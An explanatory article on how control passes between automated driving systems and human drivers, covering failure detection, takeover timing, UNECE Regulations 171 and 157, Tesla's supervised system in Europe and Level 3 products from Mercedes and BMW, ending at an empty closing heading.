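# Handing control between an automated driving system and a human operator: detecting failure, warning and takeover

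## What a handover is and why a car needs one

In a car that can drive itself part of the time, a handover is the transfer of driving between an automated system and a person. Driving automation is any system that continuously steers, brakes and accelerates. Engineers build each system for particular roads, speeds, weather and traffic, called its operating conditions (the operational design domain in the standards). When the car reaches the limits of those conditions, or part of the system breaks down, someone or something else has to take over. Engineers call this role the fallback. Most handovers are uneventful, such as when a driver takes the wheel back at a motorway exit. The dangerous ones start when the system misinterprets the road, and they may leave a person only a few seconds to take over, or no time at all.

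### From sensing to steering

A car that drives itself repeats the same loop many times a second. Cameras, radar and sometimes lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, collect data about the surroundings. Software combines these data, often with a stored map, into a world model, which represents where the lane runs, what is nearby and how fast it is moving. The software then predicts how the scene will change over the next few seconds and chooses a path and speed, which the steering, brakes and motor carry out. Some newer systems use a single neural network for several of these steps, but the path still depends on what the network extracts from the sensor data.

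The planning step works only from the world model. Suppose a road crew moves a motorway lane two metres to the left for a week, paints temporary orange lines, and puts a concrete barrier where the right-hand part of the lane used to be. The old white lines are still faintly visible and the car's map dates from last month, so the world model still has the lane in its old position. The planning step produces a path that leads into the barrier, even though it is centred in the modelled lane, keeps to the legal speed and leaves a proper gap to the car in front. The steering and brakes work, and an engineer who checked the plan against the model would find no mistake. The problem is a model mismatch, a difference between the world model and the real road large enough to make the planned path unsafe.

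### Which mismatches a car could notice

An outdated map is one of the easier causes to detect, because the stored lane differs from the observed one. The car at the roadworks could detect its error if the camera picked up the orange lines or the barrier. But if low sun washes out the orange paint and leaves the white lines visible, the camera's lane matches the map's, although both are wrong.

Glare of that sort degrades sensing, as do fog, dust and dirt on a lens. Here too the car has evidence of a problem, because contrast drops or a sensor stops returning data. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), requires systems that a driver must supervise to detect failures such as a blocked or misaligned sensor. Whether cars on the road do this reliably is in dispute. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to the carmaker Tesla from the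 US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, describes an alleged defect in which Tesla's Full Self-Driving fails to detect that poor visibility has degraded the system and to warn the driver appropriately. The investigation covers nine crashes and was still open at the time of the letter.

The car can also find evidence of a wrong prediction, but only late. If the model predicts that a van will wait at a junction and the van pulls out, the car can register the difference only once the van moves. The sensors cannot detect an object hidden from view, such as a child behind a parked lorry, but the car can work out which areas it cannot see and slow down for them.

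Errors in which the system misses or misclassifies an object are harder for the car to detect. If the software labels an overturned lorry as open road with high confidence, nothing in its output indicates a mistake. A second sensor that works on a different principle may contradict the first, but without one the car is unlikely to detect the error. The same kind of error can also make a car too cautious. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering association's standard vocabulary for the field, gives the example of a driverless car that stops for an object it classifies as too large to drive over, which a person looking through its cameras recognises as an empty bag.

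Finally, the car may meet conditions outside its design. One of SAE's examples is a system for motorways only, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction. The car can check its speed directly and the type of road from its map. Other limits are harder to measure, so UNECE requires that a supervised system "shall aim to detect" its boundaries, a phrase it reserves for requirements that a system may not always be able to meet. Where a system cannot detect a boundary, the manufacturer must document it and justify to the approval authority why the gap does not affect safety. These causes also overlap. The roadworks, for example, combine an old map with conditions that the designers may have excluded.

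### Who must notice and who must act

SAE sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Levels 0 and 1, the person does most or all of the driving, while a Level 5 system has no limits on where or when it can drive. Levels 2 to 4 differ in who must notice a failure and who must then act.

| Level | Who must notice | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| 2, supervised driving | The driver, who watches the road at all times | The driver, immediately |
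| 3, conditional automation | The system; the person must still react to an obvious vehicle fault, such as a burst tyre | The person, after a request from the system |
| 4, driverless operation | The system | The system, which brings the car to a safe stop |

The system steers and controls the speed at all three levels. The term "automated driving system" covers only Level 3 and above, where the system does the whole driving task, including watching the road, while it is switched on.

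At the roadworks, the driver of a Level 2 car has to see the barrier and steer, whether or not a warning sounds. A Level 3 car has to detect the problem and call the driver back. SAE International gives the example of a system that needs visible lane lines. Where the lines have faded, it bridges a short gap using its map, its other sensors or the vehicle ahead, but asks the person to drive if they stay faint for longer. A Level 4 car has to handle the problem itself, although it may ask for advice. In SAE's example, the car reports to a remote person that it cannot get past unannounced construction, the person sends it a new path, and the car drives that path. This is remote assistance rather than remote driving, because the remote person never steers or brakes.

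People often misunderstand Level 3 because the user may look away but is still part of the safety design. SAE distinguishes monitoring from receptivity, using the example of a fire alarm, which people respond to without having watched it. A Level 3 user has to be receptive but does not have to supervise. Some Level 3 systems can stop by themselves in some places, such as where there is a clear hard shoulder, but they cannot guarantee a safe stop everywhere within their operating conditions, which Level 4 requires.

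A Level 3 system asks the person to take over when it detects that it is about to leave its operating conditions or that it has suffered a failure that affects the driving. It therefore gives no warning of a mistake it doesn't detect. If it overlooks a barrier in good weather on a road it was built for, it makes no request, and the person may be watching a film, as Level 3 allows.

The levels also describe what the manufacturer intends, and real behaviour can differ. In SAE's terms, a Level 3 user who falls asleep is still the fallback. The manufacturer assigns a system's level, and SAE says no set of tests can conclusively establish it.

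### Kinds of handover

A planned handover happens at a point the system can foresee, such as the end of a motorway. A car with a route and a map can give notice long in advance. A Level 4 car may also alert its occupant before the motorway ends, but SAE does not count this as a request to intervene, because the car will stop safely by itself if the occupant sleeps through the alert.

The system requests a handover because of something it detects during the drive, such as a crash scene, police diverting traffic or a failed radar. After the request, a Level 3 system keeps driving for at least several seconds and may slow down to give the person more time.

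The driver can also start a handover without any request, by braking or turning the wheel. Drivers ordinarily correct a Level 2 system this way, and UNECE requires that they be able to override its steering with no more than 50 newtons of force, roughly what it takes to lift a five-kilogram weight. UNECE also requires a warning to take over at once, called a direct control alert, if the driver keeps looking away from the road despite earlier warnings. Because inattention triggers this alert, its absence does not mean that the system has interpreted the road correctly.

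In a silent failure, the automation goes wrong without warning. A handover can begin only after the person notices the problem from the road or the car's movement. NHTSA describes something similar in the nine Tesla crashes, where the drivers may not have known that the conditions had impaired the system or that they needed to step in.

### The time available

Four terms describe the timing of a handover. The takeover request is the signal for the driver to resume driving; SAE calls it a request to intervene, and the UN calls it a transition demand in its rules. The time budget runs from that signal until the system reaches its limit or the car reaches the hazard. Takeover time runs from the signal, or from the critical event if there is no signal, to the driver's first deliberate control input. If nobody takes over, the system may perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, in which it stops the car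 by itself, either in the lane or after moving out of traffic.

Researchers have measured takeover time in different ways. Some measure it up to the moment the driver's hands return to the wheel. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, measure it up to the first conscious input, which studies usually identify by a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed beyond 10 per cent of its travel. They prefer this definition because returning the hands to the wheel is largely a reflex and takes about the same time across situations. The first conscious input only begins a manoeuvre, however, and it may be the wrong one.

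A handover can prevent a crash only if

$$t_{\text{last}} - t_{\text{sense}} > t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{warn}} + t_{\text{takeover}}$$

On the left, $t_{\text{sense}}$ is the moment when the mismatch could first be sensed, and $t_{\text{last}}$ is the last moment when braking or steering can still avoid the crash. The right side is the sum of the time the system takes to detect the mismatch, the time from detection to the warning, and the takeover time. In a silent failure, the warning term disappears and the person has to notice the mismatch. In a driverless car, the machine's reaction time replaces the takeover time.

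NHTSA has asked Tesla for much the same quantities: the time from when glare, fog or dust comes into view to when the system detects it, the time from detection to any alert, and the time from alert to disengagement. It has also asked for a list of the conditions that the system cannot detect. Under those conditions, $t_{\text{notice}}$ has no upper limit, so no human response is fast enough to satisfy the inequality.

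The driver has less time to respond than the full time budget, because the last part of the budget is needed for the braking or steering itself. Liang and colleagues therefore treat the budget as takeover time plus a buffer. They also warn against making the budget too long, since drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm.

Seconds become easier to judge as distances. A car covers 13.9 metres each second at 50 km/h and 36.1 metres at 130 km/h.

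| Time | Distance at 50 km/h | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 14 m | 36 m |
| 3 seconds | 42 m | 108 m |
| 7 seconds | 97 m | 253 m |
| 10 seconds | 139 m | 361 m |

Experiments commonly give the driver seven seconds to take over. To give that much warning at motorway speed, the system has to detect the problem about 250 metres ahead.

Some invented but plausible figures show how narrow the margin can be. Suppose the camera can detect the moved lane 200 metres before the barrier, and the car needs the last two seconds to steer around it. Noticing the moved lane takes half a second, the warning takes another half second, and the takeover takes three seconds, close to the average across studies. The time needed is then four seconds. At 130 km/h the car reaches the barrier in about 5.5 seconds, which leaves 3.5 seconds available, so the handover comes too late. At 120 km/h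 the time available is exactly four seconds, and at 50 km/h it is more than twelve. Some drivers respond more slowly than average, so a margin that is long enough for the typical driver will be too short for some others.

### Three views of the fallback

One view is that a driver should supervise all the time, because their eyes are already on the road and they may catch a mismatch that the car cannot detect, without a takeover request. UNECE bases Regulation 171 on this arrangement and keeps the driver responsible throughout, but it also acknowledges that drivers tend to watch a system less closely as it improves.

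Others would let the driver look away and take back control on request, as UN Regulation 157 permits for certain systems. The driver then doesn't have to monitor the car, but safety depends on the car detecting its limits early enough and on the driver taking over in time.

In the third view, the car must reach a safe stop by itself, without a person as the fallback. Regulators have begun to prepare for such cars. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). François Guichard, secretary of the UN working party behind the rules, expects them to enter into force in January 2027 (The Korea Herald, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*).

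The disagreement is partly about responsibility. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, argues in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that responsibility should not pass to the user while an automated system is driving, and that regulators should not underestimate what supervising demands of people. But much of the dispute is about questions that evidence can answer. How early can a car detect that its own model is wrong? Can people keep watching a system that hardly ever fails? How long does someone who has been reading need before they can drive well again, and do better warnings shorten that time? Is it safe for a car to stop by itself in a motorway lane? Under any arrangement, some objects appear too late for a person to respond, so the car has to react alone. UNECE's Regulation 171 already requires automatic emergency braking on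 every vehicle with a supervised system.

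## The case for a driver who supervises all the time

A Level 2 car does not need to detect its own errors, because a driver who is already watching can correct an error that the software fails to detect, as with the moved lane at the roadworks.

UNECE applies much the same reasoning in Regulation 171. It accepts that a supervised system may fail to recognise some conditions around the car and may be unable to follow every national traffic rule, because the driver is supposed to compensate. A Level 3 system gets no such allowance within its operating conditions.

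### What the makers offer

Tesla, Ford and General Motors all sell supervised systems, and BMW and Mercedes-Benz returned to them in 2026 as they phased out their first Level 3 options. The market analysts S&P Global attributed the move to cost, weak demand and liability. A supervised system needs less hardware, and the driver stays responsible for it. Cost also matters for safety, because a cheaper system can reach far more cars.

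A supervised system can also work on far more roads, because a maker can release it on roads where it sometimes fails, as long as the driver can be relied on to catch the failures. BMW's motorway assistant drives hands-off at up to 130 km/h and changes lane when the driver confirms with a glance. The same package recognises traffic lights in town. Mercedes developed its MB.Drive Assist Pro with the chipmaker Nvidia to cover both motorways and cities. Tesla's system goes furthest and is meant for most of an ordinary journey, including city streets.

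The makers also expect their systems to improve with use. Tesla says it trained its software on billions of kilometres of real driving (Electrek, 2026), and its European customers add more than a million kilometres a day. A large fleet encounters rare situations sooner than a small one, and each driver correction shows where the software may have gone wrong. Improvements reach European drivers more slowly than American ones because a European authority tests each update before Tesla can ship it, according to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish*.

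Finally, the person and the machine may catch each other's errors. The car brakes for the driver who has missed a stationary queue, and the driver steers for the car that has missed a barrier. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, calls Tesla's system a supplement to the driver. The half of this argument that concerns the machine's errors can be written as a product:

$$P(\text{uncorrected error}) = P(\text{system errs}) \times P(\text{driver misses it} \mid \text{system errs})$$

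In an invented example, a system makes a dangerous error every 10,000 km and the driver catches 99 out of 100, so one error per million kilometres gets through. A new version errs only once every 100,000 km, but the driver has come to trust it and catches only 90 out of 100. One error per million kilometres still gets through, so the car is no safer even though the software makes a tenth as many errors. The makers' case therefore depends on drivers still missing only a small share of errors as errors become rarer, and the experiments on attention have to settle whether they do.

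### What the safety figures compare

Tesla reported in September 2026 that, over 100 million kilometres in five European countries between April and August, its drivers had 4.1 times fewer accidents with the system than when driving manually. Clubic pointed out in *Tesla repousse encore l’arrivée de son FSD dans l’Union européenne* that no independent body has audited the data.

Even if every number is right, the comparison may be misleading, because drivers choose when to switch the system on and may prefer easy roads. Suppose crashes are four times as common per kilometre in town as on motorways, and that drivers do 80 per cent of their assisted kilometres on motorways but only 30 per cent of their manual ones. Manual driving will then show nearly twice the crash rate of assisted driving, even if the two are equally safe on each type of road. A fair comparison has to match the roads, and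 preferably the weather, the time of day and the drivers as well.

The figure also describes the driver and the car together. That is the right measure for deciding whether people should buy such a car, but it doesn't show how often the software erred and the driver prevented a crash. And 100 million kilometres is a short distance for judging the rate of fatal crashes. Western European countries record only a few road deaths per billion kilometres, so one would expect less than one death over that distance even without driver assistance.

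RDW had a better baseline for its own assessment. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes a comparison between test vehicles that had the system and recent Teslas that lacked it but met European safety rules. This removes much of the advantage a new car has over an old one. However, test drivers may supervise the system more carefully than commuters do after a few months of owning the car.

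RDW also reported in June 2026 that nearly 40,000 Teslas had covered about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands since the approval "without any relevant incidents", but it did not define a relevant incident in that report. By a statistical rule of thumb, after zero events in $n$ kilometres the true rate could plausibly be as high as $3/n$, which here is one relevant incident every eight million kilometres. The system is therefore unlikely to be very bad, but we cannot tell from the Dutch record whether it is good or average.

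Outsiders have little information with which to check any of this. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that RDW sealed its safety review at Tesla's request. In the United States, Tesla blacked out the crash narrative, the software version and the operating area in its reports on two fatal crashes in October 2025. In each crash, a 2020 Model 3 stopped in a live motorway lane with driver assistance engaged, and other vehicles hit it.

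### How Regulation 171 checks the driver

Because the system depends on the driver to supervise it, much of UNECE Regulation 171 is meant to ensure that the driver is watching. The regulation defines disengagement as the system's determination that the driver is currently unable to perceive, plan or decide safely and to intervene. In practice, the system checks the driver's hands and eyes.

A driver's hands count as disengaged as soon as they leave the wheel. The system tracks the driver's gaze, and sometimes head posture, to check whether the driver is looking at an area that matters for driving at that moment. The manufacturer lists these areas, but UNECE does not allow the list to include the dashboard. To count as watching again, the driver has to look back for at least 200 milliseconds, and longer if the situation calls for it. Because that minimum is so short, manufacturers also need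 a way to deal with drivers who repeatedly look away for brief periods.

UNECE concedes that current systems cannot directly detect a driver whose eyes are on the road and whose mind is elsewhere.

The original text of 2024 sets these latest times for a driver who looks away at more than 10 km/h and does not look back:

| Time since looking away | What the car must have done by then | Distance at 130 km/h |
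|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Asked for eyes on the road | 181 m |
| 8 seconds | Repeated the request more strongly, with sound or vibration | 289 m |
| 13 seconds | Told the driver to take control at once (direct control alert) | 469 m |
| 18 seconds | Begun to stop the car by itself | 650 m |

The warnings for hands off the wheel escalate more slowly. The car must prompt the driver to hold the wheel after five seconds, or after ten if it can confirm that the driver's eyes are on the road. If the hands stay off, it must add a sound or vibration within ten more seconds and begin the stop within another ten. Manufacturers may shorten these times, skip stages or combine warnings.

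If the driver remains unresponsive, the car activates what UNECE calls a risk mitigation function and brings itself to a safe stop. On a motorway, a car that can propose lane changes must also be able to move towards a slower or emergency lane when this is possible and safe. A driver who lets this happen more than once in a journey cannot switch the system on again until the next start. The stop gives a Level 2 car a fallback if the driver falls asleep or becomes ill. It does little to help if the driver is looking straight at a hazard but fails to react, since the driver's hands and eyes would not trigger it.

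### What the amendments allow

UNECE has loosened the rules in stages since 2024. The first set of amendments, the 01 series, became binding on 26 September 2025 (United Nations, 2025). It covers hands-off driving and lets the car start a manoeuvre such as a lane change without the driver's confirmation. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported that BMW was the first manufacturer in Germany to win approval for a hands-off system under Regulation 171.

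The amended text in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025) lets the car start a manoeuvre only on a motorway and only while it is still enforcing its requests for hands on the wheel, so a driver cannot combine hands-off driving with manoeuvres the car starts itself. The car must give the driver time to refuse, and it may not begin if it has asked the driver to look at the road within the last seven seconds. At least once a month, while the car is stationary, the driver must confirm having read and understood the information about the system. The interval can be up to three months if the car can tell its users apart.

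Under another rule, a car on a motorway that can start manoeuvres or drive hands-off "shall aim" to react to construction zones, closed lanes and toll stations by warning the driver, demanding that the driver take over or carrying on if it can. Because this wording is softer than a requirement to react, a car that misses the orange lines at roadworks can still comply.

A second set, the 02 series, would remove the main restriction. Cars could start manoeuvres with the driver's hands off the wheel on motorways and on the wheel on all other roads, including city streets. The UN working party on automated vehicles adopted the draft in January 2026 and sent it on for a vote that June. According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's asked something similar. The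 head of the drafting group, a Russian delegate, answered that each phase adds new uses and is not meant to repair safety deficiencies in the one before. Norway welcomed the better driver monitoring but worried that the extensions may bring supervised systems too close to automated ones.

Another proposal, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would let drivers take their hands off the wheel on "highway-like" roads at up to 130 km/h. According to the session notes beside GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA*, China objected in May 2026 that "highway-like" did not fit its road classification, and Norway asked what the safety benefit would be. The working party sent a package of amendments to a vote in November.

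The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group in Brussels, opposes this direction. In *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), it argues that as systems improve, people turn from active drivers into passive supervisors, a role they perform badly. It also doubts the central safeguard, because a camera can establish where someone is looking but not whether they are ready to act. UNECE has conceded this limitation, but the two disagree on whether monitoring the eyes is still good enough. Delegates who asked for safety data in January were invited to submit their own.

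### Tesla's approval in Europe

On 10 April 2026 RDW approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for use in the Netherlands. In Europe an authority must approve a system first, whereas in the United States manufacturers certify their own cars and the regulator checks afterwards. Regulation 171 alone was not enough for Tesla's approval. Tesla also needed an exemption under Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law, which covers new technology that does not fit the existing rules (UNN, *Tesla still without FSD Autopilot in the EU*, 2026). Ford had used the same article for its hands-off motorway system, BlueCruise.

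Drivers of approved cars can already take their hands off the wheel on motorways. Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, says Tesla's system departs from the rules because it does not require drivers' continuous physical participation at all and can adapt its speed to the surrounding traffic. Drivers must still watch the road and keep their hands free to take the wheel at once. Reading a newspaper, for example, remains forbidden, according to RDW. RDW also warns that the European and American versions run different software and are not comparable, so safety figures from one continent do not carry over to the other.

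The testing took more than eighteen months. Electrek lists over 4,500 track scenarios, 13,000 rides with customers and documents on more than 400 requirements. RDW ran more than 1,000 tests over 3,000 hours, on tracks and public roads, in busy city traffic and extreme weather. It concluded in April that the strict monitoring of the driver made the system safer than other driver assistance systems. By June it was more cautious, describing the system as "at least as safe" as the others. RDW has also increased the frequency of Tesla's reporting from once a year to once a month.

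In *Questions regarding the Approval of FSD Supervised*, the safety council ETSC asks RDW how reliably the car detects a driver who is holding something, whether anyone tested the system in other member states, and how far RDW took the unfinished 02 series into account. The question about other member states matters most for an EU-wide approval, because road markings, signs and driving habits differ a good deal between places like Utrecht and Naples.

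One of governments' two main complaints has been about the system's name. Germany's transport ministry objected to it, and in October 2026 Tesla renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving. RDW approved the change, which covers the display in the car, the manual and all other information for drivers. UNECE Regulation 171 already forbade manufacturers to describe a system in a way that misleads customers about its level of automation. The safety case depends on the driver watching, and a driver who takes the old name literally may well watch less.

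Speeding has been harder to settle. Tesla let drivers set a speed above the posted limit, at one point by up to 50 per cent, but the 01 series does not let drivers set a default margin over the limit. In July the French transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, rejected the system because it could drive at 70 km/h in a 50 km/h zone if other traffic was going faster. Sweden asked the EU to reject it unless Tesla removed the option to exceed the limit, and a Brussels pedestrians' association recorded speeding on 55 per cent of the 30 km/h stretches it tested. TechCentral.ie reported that Tesla then agreed with Germany to cap the margin at 10 per cent. France has since allowed road trials. Engineers from UTAC, the French testing body, are evaluating two cars and are not relying only on Tesla's data.

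By late November, twelve EU countries allowed the system, most recently Italy. They hold 28.6 per cent of the EU's population, according to Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026). Approval across the EU requires at least 15 of the 27 member states, with at least 65 per cent of the population. If all twelve voted in favour and Germany and France joined them, the total would be 14 states and 62.4 per cent, short of both thresholds. Germany has said it supports quick European approval, but France has said it will not authorise the system as it stands.

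The committee of national experts discussed the request in June and October without a vote. Grassi reports in *Le système de conduite assistée de Tesla en Europe devra attendre* that its next meeting was postponed from 1 to 15 December 2026, and the agenda allows for a vote but does not guarantee one. A rejection would keep the system out of the remaining countries. According to the Danish road authority, the Dutch approval would also lapse after six months, along with the national approvals that rest on it.

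### Who answers for a crash

Under Regulation 171, the driver is responsible even for a lane change that the car starts by itself. When others complain about speeding, governments that have approved Tesla's system reply that the driver is responsible for obeying the limit. At Level 3, the manufacturer is liable while the system is driving, and S&P Global gives this as a main reason carmakers have returned to Level 2.

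But a driver's responsibility does not always protect the manufacturer. In 2019, a man in Key Largo, Florida, was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, the company's earlier supervised system, when he reached for a phone he had dropped. The car ran through the end of a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing a young woman standing beside it and severely injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 33 per cent of the fault to Tesla and the rest to the driver. The award against Tesla, including punitive damages, was about $243 million.

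Tesla argued that the driver alone was to blame. He was speeding, his eyes were off the road, and his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed. Tesla also argued that no car from 2019 or later would have prevented the crash. The victims' lawyers accepted that the driver had been careless, but argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for roads with controlled access yet let people use it elsewhere, had done too little to keep drivers watching, and had advertised the system in a way that led them to trust it too much. The court upheld the verdict in February 2026.

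Both sides relied on the same Level 2 arrangement. The driver had agreed to supervise, and the jury assigned him two-thirds of the fault for failing to do so. But if a car is safe only while someone supervises it, keeping that person's attention is part of designing the car, and the jury held Tesla partly responsible for that. UNECE Regulation 171 similarly requires manufacturers to guard against reasonably foreseeable misuse. Reaching for a phone is surely foreseeable, yet at 100 km/h a driver who does it can travel almost 140 metres before UNECE's limits require the car to prompt them to look back at the road.

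## The case for a driver who is called back on request

In a Level 3 car with the system engaged, a driver who reaches for a dropped phone is doing nothing wrong. Supporters of Level 3 share ETSC's concern that people make poor passive supervisors, and conclude that a car should not depend on their supervision. The system must therefore detect when it is reaching its limits, call the driver back in time and keep driving safely until the driver responds.

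Letting the driver stop watching the road until called back makes the driver's job easier but requires much more of the system. In the earlier example of a supervised car, the driver caught 99 of every 100 dangerous errors. If that driver is reading instead, nearly all of those errors go uncorrected, and the same software is about a hundred times as dangerous. A Level 3 system therefore has to make far fewer undetected errors, and so far manufacturers have limited their systems to easy roads and low speeds.

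The risk that remains has two parts:

$$R = s + r\,[\,n\,c_{\text{stop}} + (1-n)\,c_{\text{takeover}}\,]$$

Here $R$ is the number of crashes per kilometre, $s$ is the rate of crashes from errors that the system never detects, $r$ is the rate of takeover requests, and $n$ is the share of those requests that go unanswered. The two $c$ terms are the chances that an automatic stop or a human takeover ends in a crash. Suppose a car makes a request every 100 km, one request in 100 goes unanswered, one automatic stop in 1,000 leads to a crash, and so does one takeover in 100,000. Handovers then cause one crash every five million kilometres. Halving the unanswered requests would prevent only about a quarter of these crashes and would not change $s$. The case for Level 3 therefore depends on good takeovers and safe stops, but most of all on a system that rarely makes errors it fails to detect.

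### The handover sequence in UN Regulation 157

The main international rules for Level 3 cars are in UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers what it calls automated lane keeping systems. An activated system has to "manage all situations including failures". It must also recognise every situation in which it needs to return control to the driver, and the manufacturer has to declare the types of situation in advance. For supervised systems, UNECE asks only that they aim to detect their boundaries. The regulation leaves manufacturers to work out how a Level 3 car will meet the stricter requirement.

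The driver can activate the system only on a road that bans pedestrians and cyclists and has a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The weather must also suit the system, and the car must pass its self-check and detect that the driver is seated, belted and available.

While the system is driving, the car keeps checking that the driver is available by looking for signs such as blinking, deliberate head movements or the use of a control that only the driver would touch. If fewer than two kinds of sign have confirmed this within the last 30 seconds, the car immediately gives a distinctive warning. If that warning continues for 15 seconds, the car issues a transition demand, the UN's term for a takeover request. It also issues one if the driver unbuckles the belt or leaves the seat for more than a second.

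Under the longest delays these rules allow, a driver could doze off and receive no transition demand for 45 seconds. The car would begin to stop ten seconds later at the earliest, after travelling about two kilometres at 130 km/h. A supervised car must prompt a driver who has looked away for five seconds. The longer delay is easier to defend at Level 3 because the system is responsible for watching the road in the meantime. But these checks establish only that someone is awake and in the seat, so a driver absorbed in a spreadsheet would pass them.

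For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, UNECE requires the demand to come early enough for the car to be stationary before it reaches that point, even if the driver never responds. If the car holds its speed $v$ for ten seconds and then brakes at a rate $a$, the distance it needs is

$$d = 10v + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

If the car brakes at 4 m/s², the most it should normally use for such a stop, the distance is about 200 metres at 60 km/h and 520 metres at 130 km/h.

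Unplanned events include roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings, an approaching ambulance and a load falling off a lorry. The regulation sets no minimum distance, but the car must issue the demand as soon as it detects one of these events or any failure that stops it from complying.

From then on, both kinds of event follow the same sequence. The distances below assume that the car keeps its speed until it starts to brake.

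| Time after the demand | What the car does | Distance at 60 km/h | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Shows a visual warning with sound, vibration or both, and suspends entertainment on its built-in displays | 0 m | 0 m |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Escalates the warning, which must now include vibration | 67 m | 144 m |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Begins a minimal risk manoeuvre if the driver has not taken over | 167 m | 361 m |
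| About 14 seconds at 60 km/h, 19 at 130 km/h | Comes to a standstill | 201 m | 524 m |

The rule on displays is sensible, but it covers only the car's own screens. If a driver is watching a film on a phone, the film keeps playing during the alarm.

During the transition phase, the system should not stop the car unless something blocks its path or the traffic requires it. To take over, the driver can grip the wheel, and the car then has to confirm that the driver is attentive, for example by checking that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. The driver can also override the system by steering, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. The car must then return to manual driving. UNECE forbids it from switching to a supervised mode that keeps steering, which could leave the driver unsure which tasks the car is still handling. Emergency braking stays on, and a steering aid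 may fade out so that the driver gets used to the wheel again.

If nobody takes over, the car switches on its hazard lights and starts the minimal risk manoeuvre. It must stop where the risk is lowest in the circumstances. That may be the hard shoulder, but a car that cannot change lanes by itself, or has no safe gap, stops in its own lane. The driver can still take over while the car brakes. Once it has stopped, the system stays off until someone restarts the car.

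The ten seconds are a minimum for ordinary cases, and the takeover experiments address whether they are long enough for someone absorbed in other work. After a severe failure, such as a loss of power supply or a sudden loss of tyre pressure, the car may begin to stop immediately, which gives the driver less time when the car is least reliable.

### When a collision is imminent

If a collision is imminent, the system performs a separate emergency manoeuvre without waiting for the driver. UNECE counts a collision as imminent when braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot prevent it. The car may then brake as hard as it can, swerve within its lane, or do both. It may cross a lane marking only if it has enough information about what is ahead, beside and behind, and if swerving is at least as safe as braking. If the driver tries to switch the system off, the car may delay this until the danger has passed.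 After the manoeuvre, the system continues driving.

The roadworks example shows how these provisions fit together. At 130 km/h the car reaches the barrier about 5.5 seconds after its camera can first detect the moved lane, which is too soon for the ten-second sequence to help. But the software detects the problem within half a second, when the car still has 182 metres in which to stop. That requires braking at 3.6 m/s², which is firm but too gentle to count as an emergency manoeuvre. The system must in any case be able to stop for a blocked lane at every speed at which it may operate.

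When the car has recognised an obstacle, it can respond without the driver's help, though that help is still useful. This is the best answer to the complaint that Level 3 expects people to wake up and save the car, but it does not cover a barrier that the software fails to recognise.

### From 60 to 130 km/h

The original text, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), took effect on 22 January 2021 and allowed only passenger cars, at up to 60 km/h, which in practice meant traffic jams. It required a forward sensor range of at least 46 metres. A car at 60 km/h covers that in 2.8 seconds, so even in a jam it would reach an obstacle first detected at that distance long before the ten seconds were over. The car could still stop in time, because braking at 4 m/s² from that speed takes 35 metres. The ten seconds are more useful when conditions worsen gradually, as with rain or fading lane markings,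 because the car can keep driving for a while.

An amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h from 4 January 2023, according to the revision history kept by GlobalAutoRegs. The current text requires that, above 60 km/h, the car be able to change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre. A car that stops in its lane in a jam is a nuisance, but if it stops in the middle lane of a fast motorway, other drivers may hit it at speed. The car must signal with its indicators and normally wait three seconds after the manoeuvre begins before it starts to change lanes. It should aim not to force a vehicle approaching from behind to brake harder than 3.7 m/s².

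The regulators kept the four-second and ten-second points when they raised the speed, so the driver has the same minimum time while the car travels more than twice as far. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) lists no change to the handover times in the four later supplements, which deal with matters such as data recording, electromagnetic interference, restarting the engine and lane changes by heavy vehicles.

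### Drive Pilot and Personal Pilot L3 on the road

The products did less than the rules allowed. Mercedes put Drive Pilot on sale in Germany in May 2022, in the S-Class and the electric EQS, with a top speed of 60 km/h. In the S-Class it cost €5,950 including tax. Mercedes later raised the top speed to 95 km/h, but only for driving in the right-hand lane behind another vehicle. Following a vehicle makes the task easier, since the one in front shows that the lane is clear and usually brakes first for obstacles.

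Drive Pilot also needed good weather. Mercedes fitted a moisture sensor in the wheel arch so that the car could detect a wet road and hand back control. Drive Pilot was the first Level 3 system offered in the United States, where owners could use it only in daylight. According to WardsAuto, it was limited there to 40 mph (64 km/h) and worked only in California and Nevada.

BMW followed in 2024 with Personal Pilot L3 for the 7 Series. According to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving*, the system cost €6,000 and worked on motorways in jams or slow traffic at up to 60 km/h. BMW advertised that it could work in the dark, which was easier with lidar because the sensor supplies its own light. The driver could answer email while the system drove.

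These limits made handovers less dangerous. If the driver does not respond, a car travelling at 60 km/h needs only about 35 metres to stop once it begins to brake, and the traffic around it is already slow. But the limits also meant that drivers lost the system when the jam cleared, rain began or the car left the approved network, and that they had to stay awake even while it was working.

### Why both makers withdrew them

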